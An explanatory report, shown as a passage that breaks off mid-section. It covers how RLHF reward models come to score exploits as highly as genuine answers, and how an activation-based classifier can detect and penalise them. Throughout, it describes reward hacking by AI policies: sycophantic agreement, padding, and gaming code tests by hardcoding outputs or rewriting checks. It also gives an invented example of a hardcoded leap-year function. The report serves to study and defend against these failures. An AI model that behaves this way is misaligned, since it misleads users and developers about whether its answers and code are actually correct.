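# Why reward models score exploits as highly as genuine answers

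## What does a reward model do, and what counts as an exploit?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two answers. They then use the score to train a language model, making high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits tasks that are easier to judge than to specify, such as giving helpful answers, since nobody has a formula for helpfulness but most people can tell which of two answers helped more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

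An answer can earn a high score by doing what the user asked, but also by agreeing with a user's mistake, running long, or passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Answers that score well in these other ways are exploits, and some score as highly as genuine answers.

### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a method that later developers have extended many times. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that its contractors had written. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version before any training against the reward is called the base policy.

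Next, the researchers sampled several answers from their models for each of about 33,000 prompts and asked a contractor to rank them. A contractor saw four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. (In the simplest version, the rater chooses between two answers.) The reward model learns only from these wins and losses. The training signal doesn't include whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its friendly tone, or whether it won narrowly or easily. Raters also disagree with each other; two of OpenAI's contractors picked the same winner about 73 percent of the time.

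The researchers built the reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained it so that the winner of each pair tended to score above the loser. The training formula, known as the Bradley-Terry loss, uses only the difference between the two scores, the score gap, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and OpenAI shifted the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

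Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by training the models on data from four fifths of their contractors at a time. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72 percent of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 70 percent of the time, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

The last step trains the policy. It generates an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that scored well. No person rates these answers. To stop the policy from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a cost for moving away from the base policy, the KL penalty:

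$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and the average is over answers that the policy generates. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the base policy. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's score. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the base policy and the less it can change to raise its score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this penalty before InstructGPT did. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the base policy, not on whether the new answers are better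 or worse.

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, they sample N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the chosen answer depends more on what the reward model scores highly, so best-of-N is also a form of optimisation, and increasing N makes it stronger.

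### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers actually wanted, which nobody observes directly. The two can differ even before any network is trained. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training comparisons, but in their final evaluations they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. A reward model that predicted the training choices perfectly would therefore still have missed part of the goal.

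Because the true reward can't be measured directly, experimenters often use a second model in its place. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced human raters with a large reward model of 70 billion parameters. This model chose the preferred answers, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers could then compute both the small models' proxy reward and the large model's "gold" reward for any answer. The method gives clean curves, but it measures the difference between two models, so it can't reveal faults that the large model shares with the small ones.

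Reward hacking is optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stands still. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal footing: a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

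where J is the reward a policy earns on average. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is a loss.

This report is largely about ties, which do not satisfy this definition. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the bedroom alone then earns the same proxy reward as cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would much rather have both. The robot has no incentive to skip or clean the kitchen. As long as it follows a fixed plan and does not mix plans at random, Skalse and colleagues count this proxy as unhackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the proxy is hackable. Similarly, when an exploit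 only ties with a genuine answer, the score gives the policy no incentive to produce the exploit or avoid it.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, since optimisation may never reach the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking by its outcome. Under this definition, it occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. This is narrower in one respect, because it excludes a policy that improves at first and then loses half its gains while its proxy score rises, as that policy still has a higher true reward than the base policy.

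### Three pairs of answers

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied three exploits: sycophancy, excess length and the gaming of code tests. The invented pairs of answers that follow, one for each exploit, show the differences.

Sycophancy means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when it is wrong or unwarranted. Suppose a user writes: "Old church windows are thicker at the bottom because glass flows slowly over the centuries, right?" The genuine answer is: "No. Glass doesn't flow measurably at room temperature. Early glassmakers produced uneven panes, and glaziers often set the thick edge at the bottom." The exploit is: "Yes, exactly. Glass is really a very slow liquid, and over several centuries gravity pulls it towards the bottom of the pane." Both answers are short, fluent and on topic,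 and both offer a mechanism. The second is an exploit only because glass doesn't flow this way, and nothing in the prompt or the second answer gives the reward model that fact.

Verbosity is length that adds no information or accuracy. The prompt here is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the genuine answer takes 26 words: "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy protein network, traps the gas as bubbles, so the dough swells." The exploit takes 74:

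Yeast feeds on sugars in bread dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy protein network, traps the gas as bubbles, so the dough rises.

The padded answer contains the whole genuine answer, surrounded by filler that wastes the reader's time but doesn't mislead anyone about bread. Anyone who looks for this exploit can therefore see it in the text.

Test gaming means making tests pass without solving the task. The prompt asks for a Python function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and three tests accompany it: 2000 and 2024 should return True, and 1900 should return False. The genuine answer is

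```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

and the exploit is

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

Both functions pass all three tests. The exploit gives the wrong result for 2028 and every other leap year the tests leave out.

None of these exploits requires the policy to intend anything. A policy that has never produced a calculated lie can still drift towards opening with "Yes, exactly" if answers that begin that way score well. A wrong answer that gets a low score is not an exploit.

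Beigi and colleagues measured how common the three behaviours become when a policy trains against a reward model without a KL penalty or other defence. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the policy, the sycophancy rate rose from 34 to 68 percent, the average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens (word fragments), and the share of gamed code solutions from 4 to 57 percent. Training therefore amplified sycophancy that was already present in the base policy. The same runs also produced a real improvement, raising the policy's success rate on unseen code tests from 32 to 37 percent. A rising score is hard to interpret partly because exploits and real gains can occur together.

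### Other things that hand out scores

A reward model is one of several sources of reward, and ties can arise in the others too. Where a computer can check the answer, developers often use a program instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such rewards as deterministic computations. The program checks whether the answer to a maths problem matches or whether the tests pass, and the same input always gets the same score. Developers don't train the program on preferences, so it doesn't favour flattery or length, but it can miss errors that its checks don't cover. A program that runs the three leap-year tests gives both functions full marks, an exact tie, because none of the tests covers 2028. A reward model that scores the same two functions from their text doesn't run them and has no test results unless someone puts them in the prompt, so if it scores them equally, it must be for a different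 reason.

The third source is a language model that judges answers according to developers' written instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instructed the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to rate answers from 0 to 9 on how precisely they followed instructions and how helpful, accurate and harmless they were. A ten-step scale is enough to produce ties, since two answers of rather different quality can both get a 7. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with smaller judges, they got a finer signal by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that puts 60 percent on 7 and 40 percent on 8 returns 7.4.

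These sources overlap. The smaller judges were trained on ratings from gpt-oss-120b, which makes them similar to a reward model, and Liu and colleagues use one term for both. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise trained a language model to judge and used its verdicts as the reward. Large training runs combine sources. According to Lambert, the last stage of training DeepSeek's R1 mixed checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Learned scores are still used because much of what people ask of a language model, such as advice or an explanation of bread, can't be checked by a program.

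In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general account that covers all three sources. They hypothesise that any evaluator compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so different behaviours end up with the same score. A flawed evaluator might, for example, be unable to distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument. This doesn't fully explain ties, because a reward model, unlike a pass/fail test, can return any number on a continuous scale. Its design would allow it to score the correct answer about church windows at 2.1 and the flattering one at −0.4. Yet genuine answers and exploits can both receive high scores, so Beigi and colleagues concluded that the score alone cannot tell them apart. A full explanation must also show how training leads a reward model to give both answers in a pair the same high score.

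## How close are the scores of genuine and exploitative answers?

Beigi and colleagues measured the difference directly. They took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores, and found that the genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. They then gave GPT-4 the text of each answer and asked it to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the answer was to be genuine. Its ratings averaged 0.78 for the genuine answers and 0.34 for the exploits. The widest separation came from a classifier that used the reward model's internal activations as its input, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21. (Another version of the paper reports 0.82 and 0.19.)

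Signs of exploitation therefore seem to appear both in the text and in the activations from which the reward model computes its score, yet the scores barely differ. The strength of this evidence depends on how Beigi and colleagues picked the 1,000 answers and where the answers came from.

### The models, the answers and the classifier

The study used language models that are small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The genuine answers came from the preference data. The exploits came from a policy that the researchers trained against the reward model while keeping its weights fixed.

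Beigi and colleagues used a different test for each exploit. For sycophancy, they checked whether a model kept a correct answer after the user disagreed. For verbosity, they recorded the average length of answers and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the answer in the same order. For code, the policy wrote solutions to problems with visible tests, and GPT-4 classified each one as solving the problem or gaming the tests, for instance by hardcoding outputs or changing the tests' assertions. They also ran the solutions on hidden tests to see how many worked.

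Some of the answers labelled "genuine" are exploits too if the raters behind the preference data sometimes chose flattery or padding. GPT-4 also both labels gamed code and serves as a detector in the study, so its results on code may partly reflect agreement with itself.

The classifier is a neural network with three or four hidden layers. For each answer it takes 4,096 numbers, the activations inside the reward model, and returns a probability that the answer is genuine. A standard reward model turns such a list of numbers into a score with a weighted sum:

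$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Two answers get the same score whenever the weighted differences between their activations add up to zero. For example, with two activations and weights of 1 and 0, the lists (2, 5) and (2, −3) both score 2 + b, even though their second numbers differ. With 4,096 activations, two answers can differ in 4,095 independent directions without any change in score. The activations can therefore contain evidence that an answer is padded or wrong while the score stays high, because preference training fits only the score gap.

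### What the selection does to the gap

Beigi and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 0.85, which produces much of the small gap between genuine and exploitative answers. They write that the two groups have similar scores "by construction". Matching the scores made sense for their purpose, which was to test whether a detector could distinguish the two groups where the score fails to. Similarly, if you select only men and women taller than 185 centimetres, the two groups will have nearly the same average height, but you can't infer from this how the heights of men and women compare in general.

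The scale narrows the gap further. The scores appear to run from 0 to 1, and if 1 is the maximum, two groups that both score above 0.85 can't have averages more than 0.15 apart. The selection also removed every exploit the reward model correctly scored low, so the averages don't show how often it scores exploits correctly.

Counting how many answers of each kind reach the high-scoring region is more informative, and Beigi and colleagues did this for each of the three exploits. The last column gives the exploits' share of all answers above 0.85.

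| Exploit | Genuine answers above 0.85 | Exploits above 0.85 | Exploits' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Verbosity | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Test gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

Exploits outnumber genuine answers in every row. The shares depend on how many answers of each kind the researchers scored, so they don't give the chance that a high-scoring answer from another system is an exploit. If the researchers had scored equal numbers of each kind, sycophantic answers scoring above 0.85 would have outnumbered genuine ones by about 2.3 to 1, and gamed solutions by about 150 to 1.

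Only two genuine code solutions score above 0.85, so gamed solutions seem to outscore genuine ones on code rather than tie with them. This gives a policy an incentive to game the tests, which a tie would not. Two solutions are also far too few to establish whether a detector would avoid flagging genuine code that scores highly.

### How well the activations separate the two groups

The ratings of genuine answers and exploits can overlap a lot even when their averages are far apart. Ratings lie between 0 and 1, so in any pair the genuine answer can lead the exploit by at most 1. The classifier's average lead of 0.68 therefore guarantees only that the genuine answer is rated higher in at least 68 percent of pairs. For GPT-4, whose average lead is 0.44, the guaranteed minimum is 44 percent, so the average alone doesn't rule out performance as poor as guessing.

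The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random exploit as more suspect than a random genuine answer. Random guessing gives 0.5. Beigi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for verbosity and 0.84 for test gaming when they trained and tested the classifier on the same type of exploit.

The sycophancy figure doesn't fit the reported error rates of 6.8 percent for one kind of answer and 8.6 percent for the other. Given a random exploit and a random genuine answer, the classifier puts both on the correct side of its threshold with a probability of 0.914 × 0.932, or about 0.85. Whenever it does, it also ranks the exploit as more suspect, so the AUC must be at least 0.85.

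An AUC of 0.82 must then come from other test answers or another training run, unless one of the figures is wrong. Different test answers are a plausible explanation, because the study used more than one set. The table above covers 44 genuine answers, whereas the comparison of averages used 500, all of which scored above 0.85. It is safer to rely on the lower figure, 0.82, which means that the classifier gets the order wrong in roughly 18 of every 100 pairs.

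The signal also takes some work to extract. Beigi and colleagues trained the classifier both to predict the label and, through a contrastive objective, to draw answers of the same kind together and push different kinds apart. This gave an average AUC of 0.82 over the three exploits, compared with 0.76 for label prediction alone and 0.73 for the contrastive objective alone. When they kept the classifier from learning its own representation of the activations, the AUC fell to 0.70.

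Larger classifiers also performed better, with those of 5 to 10 million parameters reaching only 0.65 to 0.76. Performance levelled off at about 25 million parameters for verbosity, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for test gaming, which suggests that verbosity is the easiest of the three to recognise from the activations.

### Exploitation or authorship?

In the set of 1,000, every genuine answer came from the preference data and every exploit came from a trained policy, so a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the policy's style, without detecting exploitation.

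Reward models' scores depend partly on who wrote a text. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that a reward model scored text from language models trained on human preferences higher than text written by people. It then trained the reward model further to widen this difference and used it to detect machine-written text. Preference data often include answers from language models, so the contrast in authorship is less stark in Beigi and colleagues' set. But a policy trained for thousands of steps against one reward model may still write in a recognisable way.

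Benchmarks that combine several datasets face a milder form of this problem. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 answers from six public datasets, giving them only the text. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUC of 0.962 on the pooled answers. The researchers warned that pooling can raise a detector's score for separating easy exploits in one dataset from easy clean answers in another, so they also averaged the AUCs calculated within each dataset. This lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's result to 0.943 but raised that of GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector, from 0.817 to 0.857, so pooling can distort results in both directions. The same correction is impossible for Beigi and colleagues' 1,000 answers, because each of their two sources contains only one kind of answer.

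These figures don't establish that reading the text works better than using activations. Many of the exploits in *RH-Detect* are blatant. In one example, a model replaces the function that checks its solution with one that always reports success. The four strongest detectors with full results classified this type of case with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. Sycophancy doesn't occur in this part of the benchmark, and Quan and colleagues didn't select answers for high reward scores. The same four detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which models use tools over many turns than on the rest.

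Beigi and colleagues trained the classifier on one exploit and tested it on the others, which gives some evidence on the question of authorship. The table shows the AUC for these transfer tests.

| Trained on | Tested on sycophancy | Tested on verbosity | Tested on test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Verbosity | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Test gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

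After training on sycophancy, the classifier scored 0.58 on code, not far above guessing. If it had only learned to recognise the output of a trained policy, it should have worked across all three tasks, so it must have learned something more specific. That could be either the exploits or the policy's conversational style, because a policy's style may differ between conversation and code as much as its exploits do. Similarly, the good transfer between sycophancy and verbosity could come from what the exploits have in common or from a shared conversational style.

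A cleaner test would compare exploits with good answers from the same policy. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They used GPT-4 to identify the hacked answers from a trained policy, then looked at where all the answers fell in the internal representation of a reward model they had modified to discard information irrelevant to preferences. The trained policy's normal answers lay close to the base policy's answers, but its hacked answers lay far from them. This pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

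The same policy wrote both groups of answers, so authorship can't explain that separation. The result makes it more likely that Beigi and colleagues' classifier also detects exploitation to some degree. It isn't a replication, though, because Miao and colleagues changed the reward model and focused mostly on faults such as redundant or overcautious answers. Their result also doesn't show that hacked and normal answers with equal scores would separate in an ordinary reward model.

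### What happened when the classifier changed the reward

Beigi and colleagues first trained policies on the reward model's score alone, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The score rose throughout training, but their measure of true quality peaked and then declined. The decline began after about 1,000 steps for code, 3,500 for verbosity and 4,000 for sycophancy.

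They attribute the early decline on code to the policy quickly finding ways to game the tests. Their other training curves fit this explanation poorly, since all three exploits stay near their starting rates until about step 1,500. Test gaming then rises fastest of the three and levels off at around 59 percent near step 4,000. Something else may therefore have caused the first part of the decline, unless the two sets of curves come from different runs.

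They then used the classifier to reduce the reward for suspicious answers:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

A is the classifier's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity of the penalty. At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect. With γ at 2, the setting for sycophancy and verbosity, an answer with the average values for the genuine group gets 0.91 × 0.89², or 0.72. One with the average values for exploits gets 0.89 × 0.21², or 0.04. A score gap of 0.02 becomes one of 0.68. (The formula works as a penalty only while scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

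The next table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | Base policy | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 36.2 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 38.4 |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Average length (tokens) | 148 | 347 | 268 | 162 |
| ROUGE-L | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Gamed code solutions (%) | 4.2 | 61.3 | 48.5 | 19.6 |
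| Success on hidden tests (%) | 28.5 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

With the classifier, sycophancy and length returned almost to their starting levels, and the policy kept all the quality gains from PPO. Test gaming fell to 19.6 percent, less than a third of the rate under plain PPO but still more than four times the base policy's rate. Beigi and colleagues also tried four other defences, including an ensemble of reward models, but none brought gaming below 39.8 percent or sycophancy below 47.2 percent.

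As with Llama 3.1, plain PPO improved the policy's success on hidden tests despite the gaming. The code run wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if hidden tests were the true reward, because the trained policy scored higher on them than the base policy. A developer who looked only at the hidden tests would have seen an improvement and missed that the policy was gaming most of its solutions.

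The comparison with the KL penalty also bears on the question of authorship. If the classifier only flagged answers that didn't resemble the preference data, gating the reward would work much like a KL penalty, since both would keep the policy close to familiar text. But the classifier reduced all three exploits further than the KL penalty did, without reducing helpfulness. This suggests that it detects exploits, though the result depends on how strong a KL penalty the researchers chose. A larger β might have suppressed more of the exploits, but it would probably have reduced helpfulness more.

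Increasing γ from 0 improved the quality of answers until γ reached 2 for sycophancy and verbosity and 3 for code. In further tests with the default settings, sycophancy was 36.4 percent, length was 157 tokens and gaming was 18.4 percent. When Beigi and colleagues varied the main training settings one at a time, sycophancy ranged from 34.9 to 43.0 percent and gaming from 17.5 to 29.6 percent, so gaming is more sensitive to tuning than sycophancy.

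Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from faults in the preference data. For example, if raters consistently preferred a certain kind of flattery, the classifier's examples of genuine answers would include flattering ones, and it would learn to accept them as genuine.

### Transfer from one exploit to another

Policies that learned one exploit also became more prone to the others. Training on code alone raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the policy received no reward for flattery and saw no conversations in training. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of test gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent and that of verbosity from 8.1 to 35.2 percent.

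According to the paper, training on all three tasks together produced more hacking than training on any one of them. Its figures support this only for verbosity, which reached 78.1 percent, against 52.3 percent when the policy trained on that task alone. Sycophancy (68.9 percent against 72.4) and gaming (59.7 against 61.3) were slightly lower with combined training.

In a two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations, sycophantic and verbose answers occupy nearly the same region, while gamed code forms a separate cluster nearby. Beigi and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and verbosity exploit similar features of the reward model. That fits how well the classifier transfers between those two exploits, but it doesn't explain how the policies behaved. Training on verbosity raised sycophancy by only 5.6 points, while training on code, the more distant exploit, raised it by 22.5. The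 tendency to exploit seems to spread between tasks for some reason other than similar activations in the reward model.

The defence also carried over from one exploit to another. A classifier trained only on sycophancy reduced average length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained only on verbosity reduced sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent. The effect on test gaming was weaker, as the classifier trained on sycophancy lowered gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, whereas one trained on gaming lowered it to 19.6 percent. A classifier trained on all three exploits came close to the specialised ones on each, with 39.2 percent sycophancy, an average length of 165 tokens and 21.4 percent gaming.

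### High scores for wrong answers in other reward models

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment by October 2026, and results from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may not hold for much larger reward models. Independent work does support the broader finding that bad answers can score very highly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They trained a small policy on problems from a mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The policy reached rewards above 0.9 while fewer than 4 percent of its answers were correct. They attribute 43 percent of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

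They also measured score gaps without first selecting answers that scored alike, by changing one thing about a solution and comparing its scores before and after. When they kept the solution but swapped the question for an unrelated one, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8. The Qwen model's score mostly stayed high, so it didn't separate solutions to the right problem from solutions to the wrong one. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score dropped by the full 1 point for some solutions but hardly moved for many others, while Skywork's dropped less overall.

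Padding and rewording changed either model's score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so neither showed the preference for length that earlier researchers had found in reward models that score whole answers. Training against them still produced exploits. Policies trained against Skywork's model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while those trained against Qwen's avoided errors by writing short solutions with little substance. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as Qwen's score for the whole solution, so a solution with few steps had few chances to lose points.

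## Why does the training objective permit equal scores?

If a rater preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for the prompt x, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function σ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 4 gives 98 percent. The loss is small when the model assigned a high probability to the rater's choice. It is 0.02 if the preferred answer scores 4 points higher than the other answer, and 4.02 if it scores 4 points lower. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

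Accuracy, length and honesty affect the scores only through the raters' choices, so a good answer and an exploit can get the same score even when training works perfectly.

### Every prompt can have its own constant

According to *Poolwise* (2026), adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x does not change the loss, the ranking of those answers, or the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. The constant can be any number and can differ between prompts, so two reward models could fit the data equally well even if one scores answers about bread dough around 5 and the other scores the same answers around −5.

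Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt can't create a tie between two of them, because the constant cancels when their rewards are compared. It doesn't change what a policy learns either, since it shifts all those rewards equally. But it affects measurements that pool prompts. Beigi and colleagues applied one threshold, 0.85, to all their answers, and some may have cleared it partly because of their prompt's constant. A model trained to reproduce numerical ratings wouldn't be free to add such a constant, because its loss penalises any departure from the ratings.

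### The best gap is the raters' log-odds

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose the first. With a score gap of g, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the raters' share. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of their choice:

$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

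| Share of raters choosing the first answer | Best score gap | Pull of one more label that agrees, 1 − σ(g) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.27 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.12 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.018 |

If the raters split evenly, a tie is the correct prediction. In the example of the two answers about church windows, if 4 percent of raters know that glass doesn't flow and the rest pick at random, the true answer wins 52 percent of the votes (4 plus half of the remaining 96), and the best score gap is 0.08. If 46 percent of raters knew, the true answer would win 73 percent and the gap would be 1, though the facts about glass would be the same. The score doesn't separate answers that raters can't tell apart, and hiring more raters of the same kind would only estimate the 0.08 more precisely.

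Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the network can represent a score function that reproduces the raters' probabilities, minimizing the loss recovers those probabilities, but only for the pairs that raters compared.

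If the winning and losing answers for each prompt come independently from two separate distributions, a correct score function exists. It is the logarithm of how often an answer appears as a winner relative to how often it appears as a loser. A padded answer and a plain one get equal scores if this ratio is the same for both. The answers may not be independent when developers create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which is a common way to build preference data cheaply.

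### When no set of scores fits the choices

Raters' preferences can also form a loop. Suppose they prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73 percent of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each comparison. Matching each preference rate requires a score gap of 1, but the gaps around a loop must add up to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when A, B and C all get the same score, even though the raters had a clear preference in every pair.

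When no set of scores fits the choices, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to those choices on average. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the typical error between the learned scores and the best-fitting ones fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that did fit.

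In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) looked for loops in 15,001 non-tied votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.5 percent (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes rank whole models and pool many users and prompts, so they provide little evidence of how often loops tie an exploit with a genuine answer.

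### Pairs that the model already ranks correctly

The last column of the table above shows how strongly a single label affects the scores during training. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and 0.018 at a gap of 4, about one twenty-eighth of its value at a gap of 0. The weight is the same whichever feature produced the gap. If length alone already puts the preferred answer 4 ahead, training on that pair does almost nothing more to make the network score the answer's accuracy.

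Labels that contradict the model's ranking affect training much more than labels that agree with it. If the rater chose the answer that the model scored 4 lower, the pair's weight is 0.98, enough to offset about 55 pairs that the model ranks correctly by the same margin. A shortcut can therefore sustain a gap of 4 only if it fails in no more than about one pair in 56.

### Correctness and length: a worked example

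Suppose that in every training pair one answer is correct and the other wrong, and the correct one is always 100 tokens longer. Raters choose it 88 percent of the time, so the best gap is 2. Let the reward model be as simple as possible, adding a weight for correctness to a weight for every 100 tokens of length:

$$r = w_c \cdot \text{correct} + w_l \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The gap in every training pair is then w_c + w_l, and any two weights that sum to 2 fit the data. A pair unlike any in training could have a correct answer of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 300.

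| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Score of the correct answer | Score of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All three models have a training loss of 0.37. They also make identical predictions on any held-out pairs from the same source, so ordinary validation can't distinguish the model that scores answers on correctness from the one that scores them only on token count.

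If both weights start at zero, training would find the tie, because each training pair pushes them up by the same amount until they stop at 1 and 1. This is also the solution with the smallest norm, since the sum of squared weights is 2 rather than 4. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a related result for least-squares regression. If gradient descent in very small steps starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one with the smallest norm. Adding a penalty on squared weights and shrinking it towards zero gives the same solution.

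The tie is exact only because of the unit used for length. If the model counts length in steps of 50 tokens, the two training answers differ by two steps, and the smallest-norm weights become 0.4 on correctness and 0.8 per step. The correct answer then scores 3.6 and the wrong one 4.8. With steps of 200 tokens, the correct answer scores 1.2 higher than the wrong one. Zhao also shows that the solution depends on how the network represents its weights. If each weight is the square of a trainable number that starts close to zero, the model with 50-token steps puts all its weight on length.

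When features occur together, gradient training tends to make the score depend on all of them, and more on those that vary most in the network's internal representation. Correctness gets no extra influence for being what the developers wanted. The balance is hard to predict in a real reward model, because the model starts from a language model and its representation changes as it trains.

Comparisons in which the correct answer is 100 tokens shorter would determine both weights, because the score gap in these pairs is w_c − w_l. If raters still choose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, this gap must also be 2, so all the weight is on correctness. If they split evenly, the weights must be equal and the tie stays, now because the raters actually trade correctness against length at that rate. If only 12 percent choose the correct answer, all the weight is on length. The new pairs remove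 the tie only if the raters recognise and value correctness.

### How far the training comparisons reach

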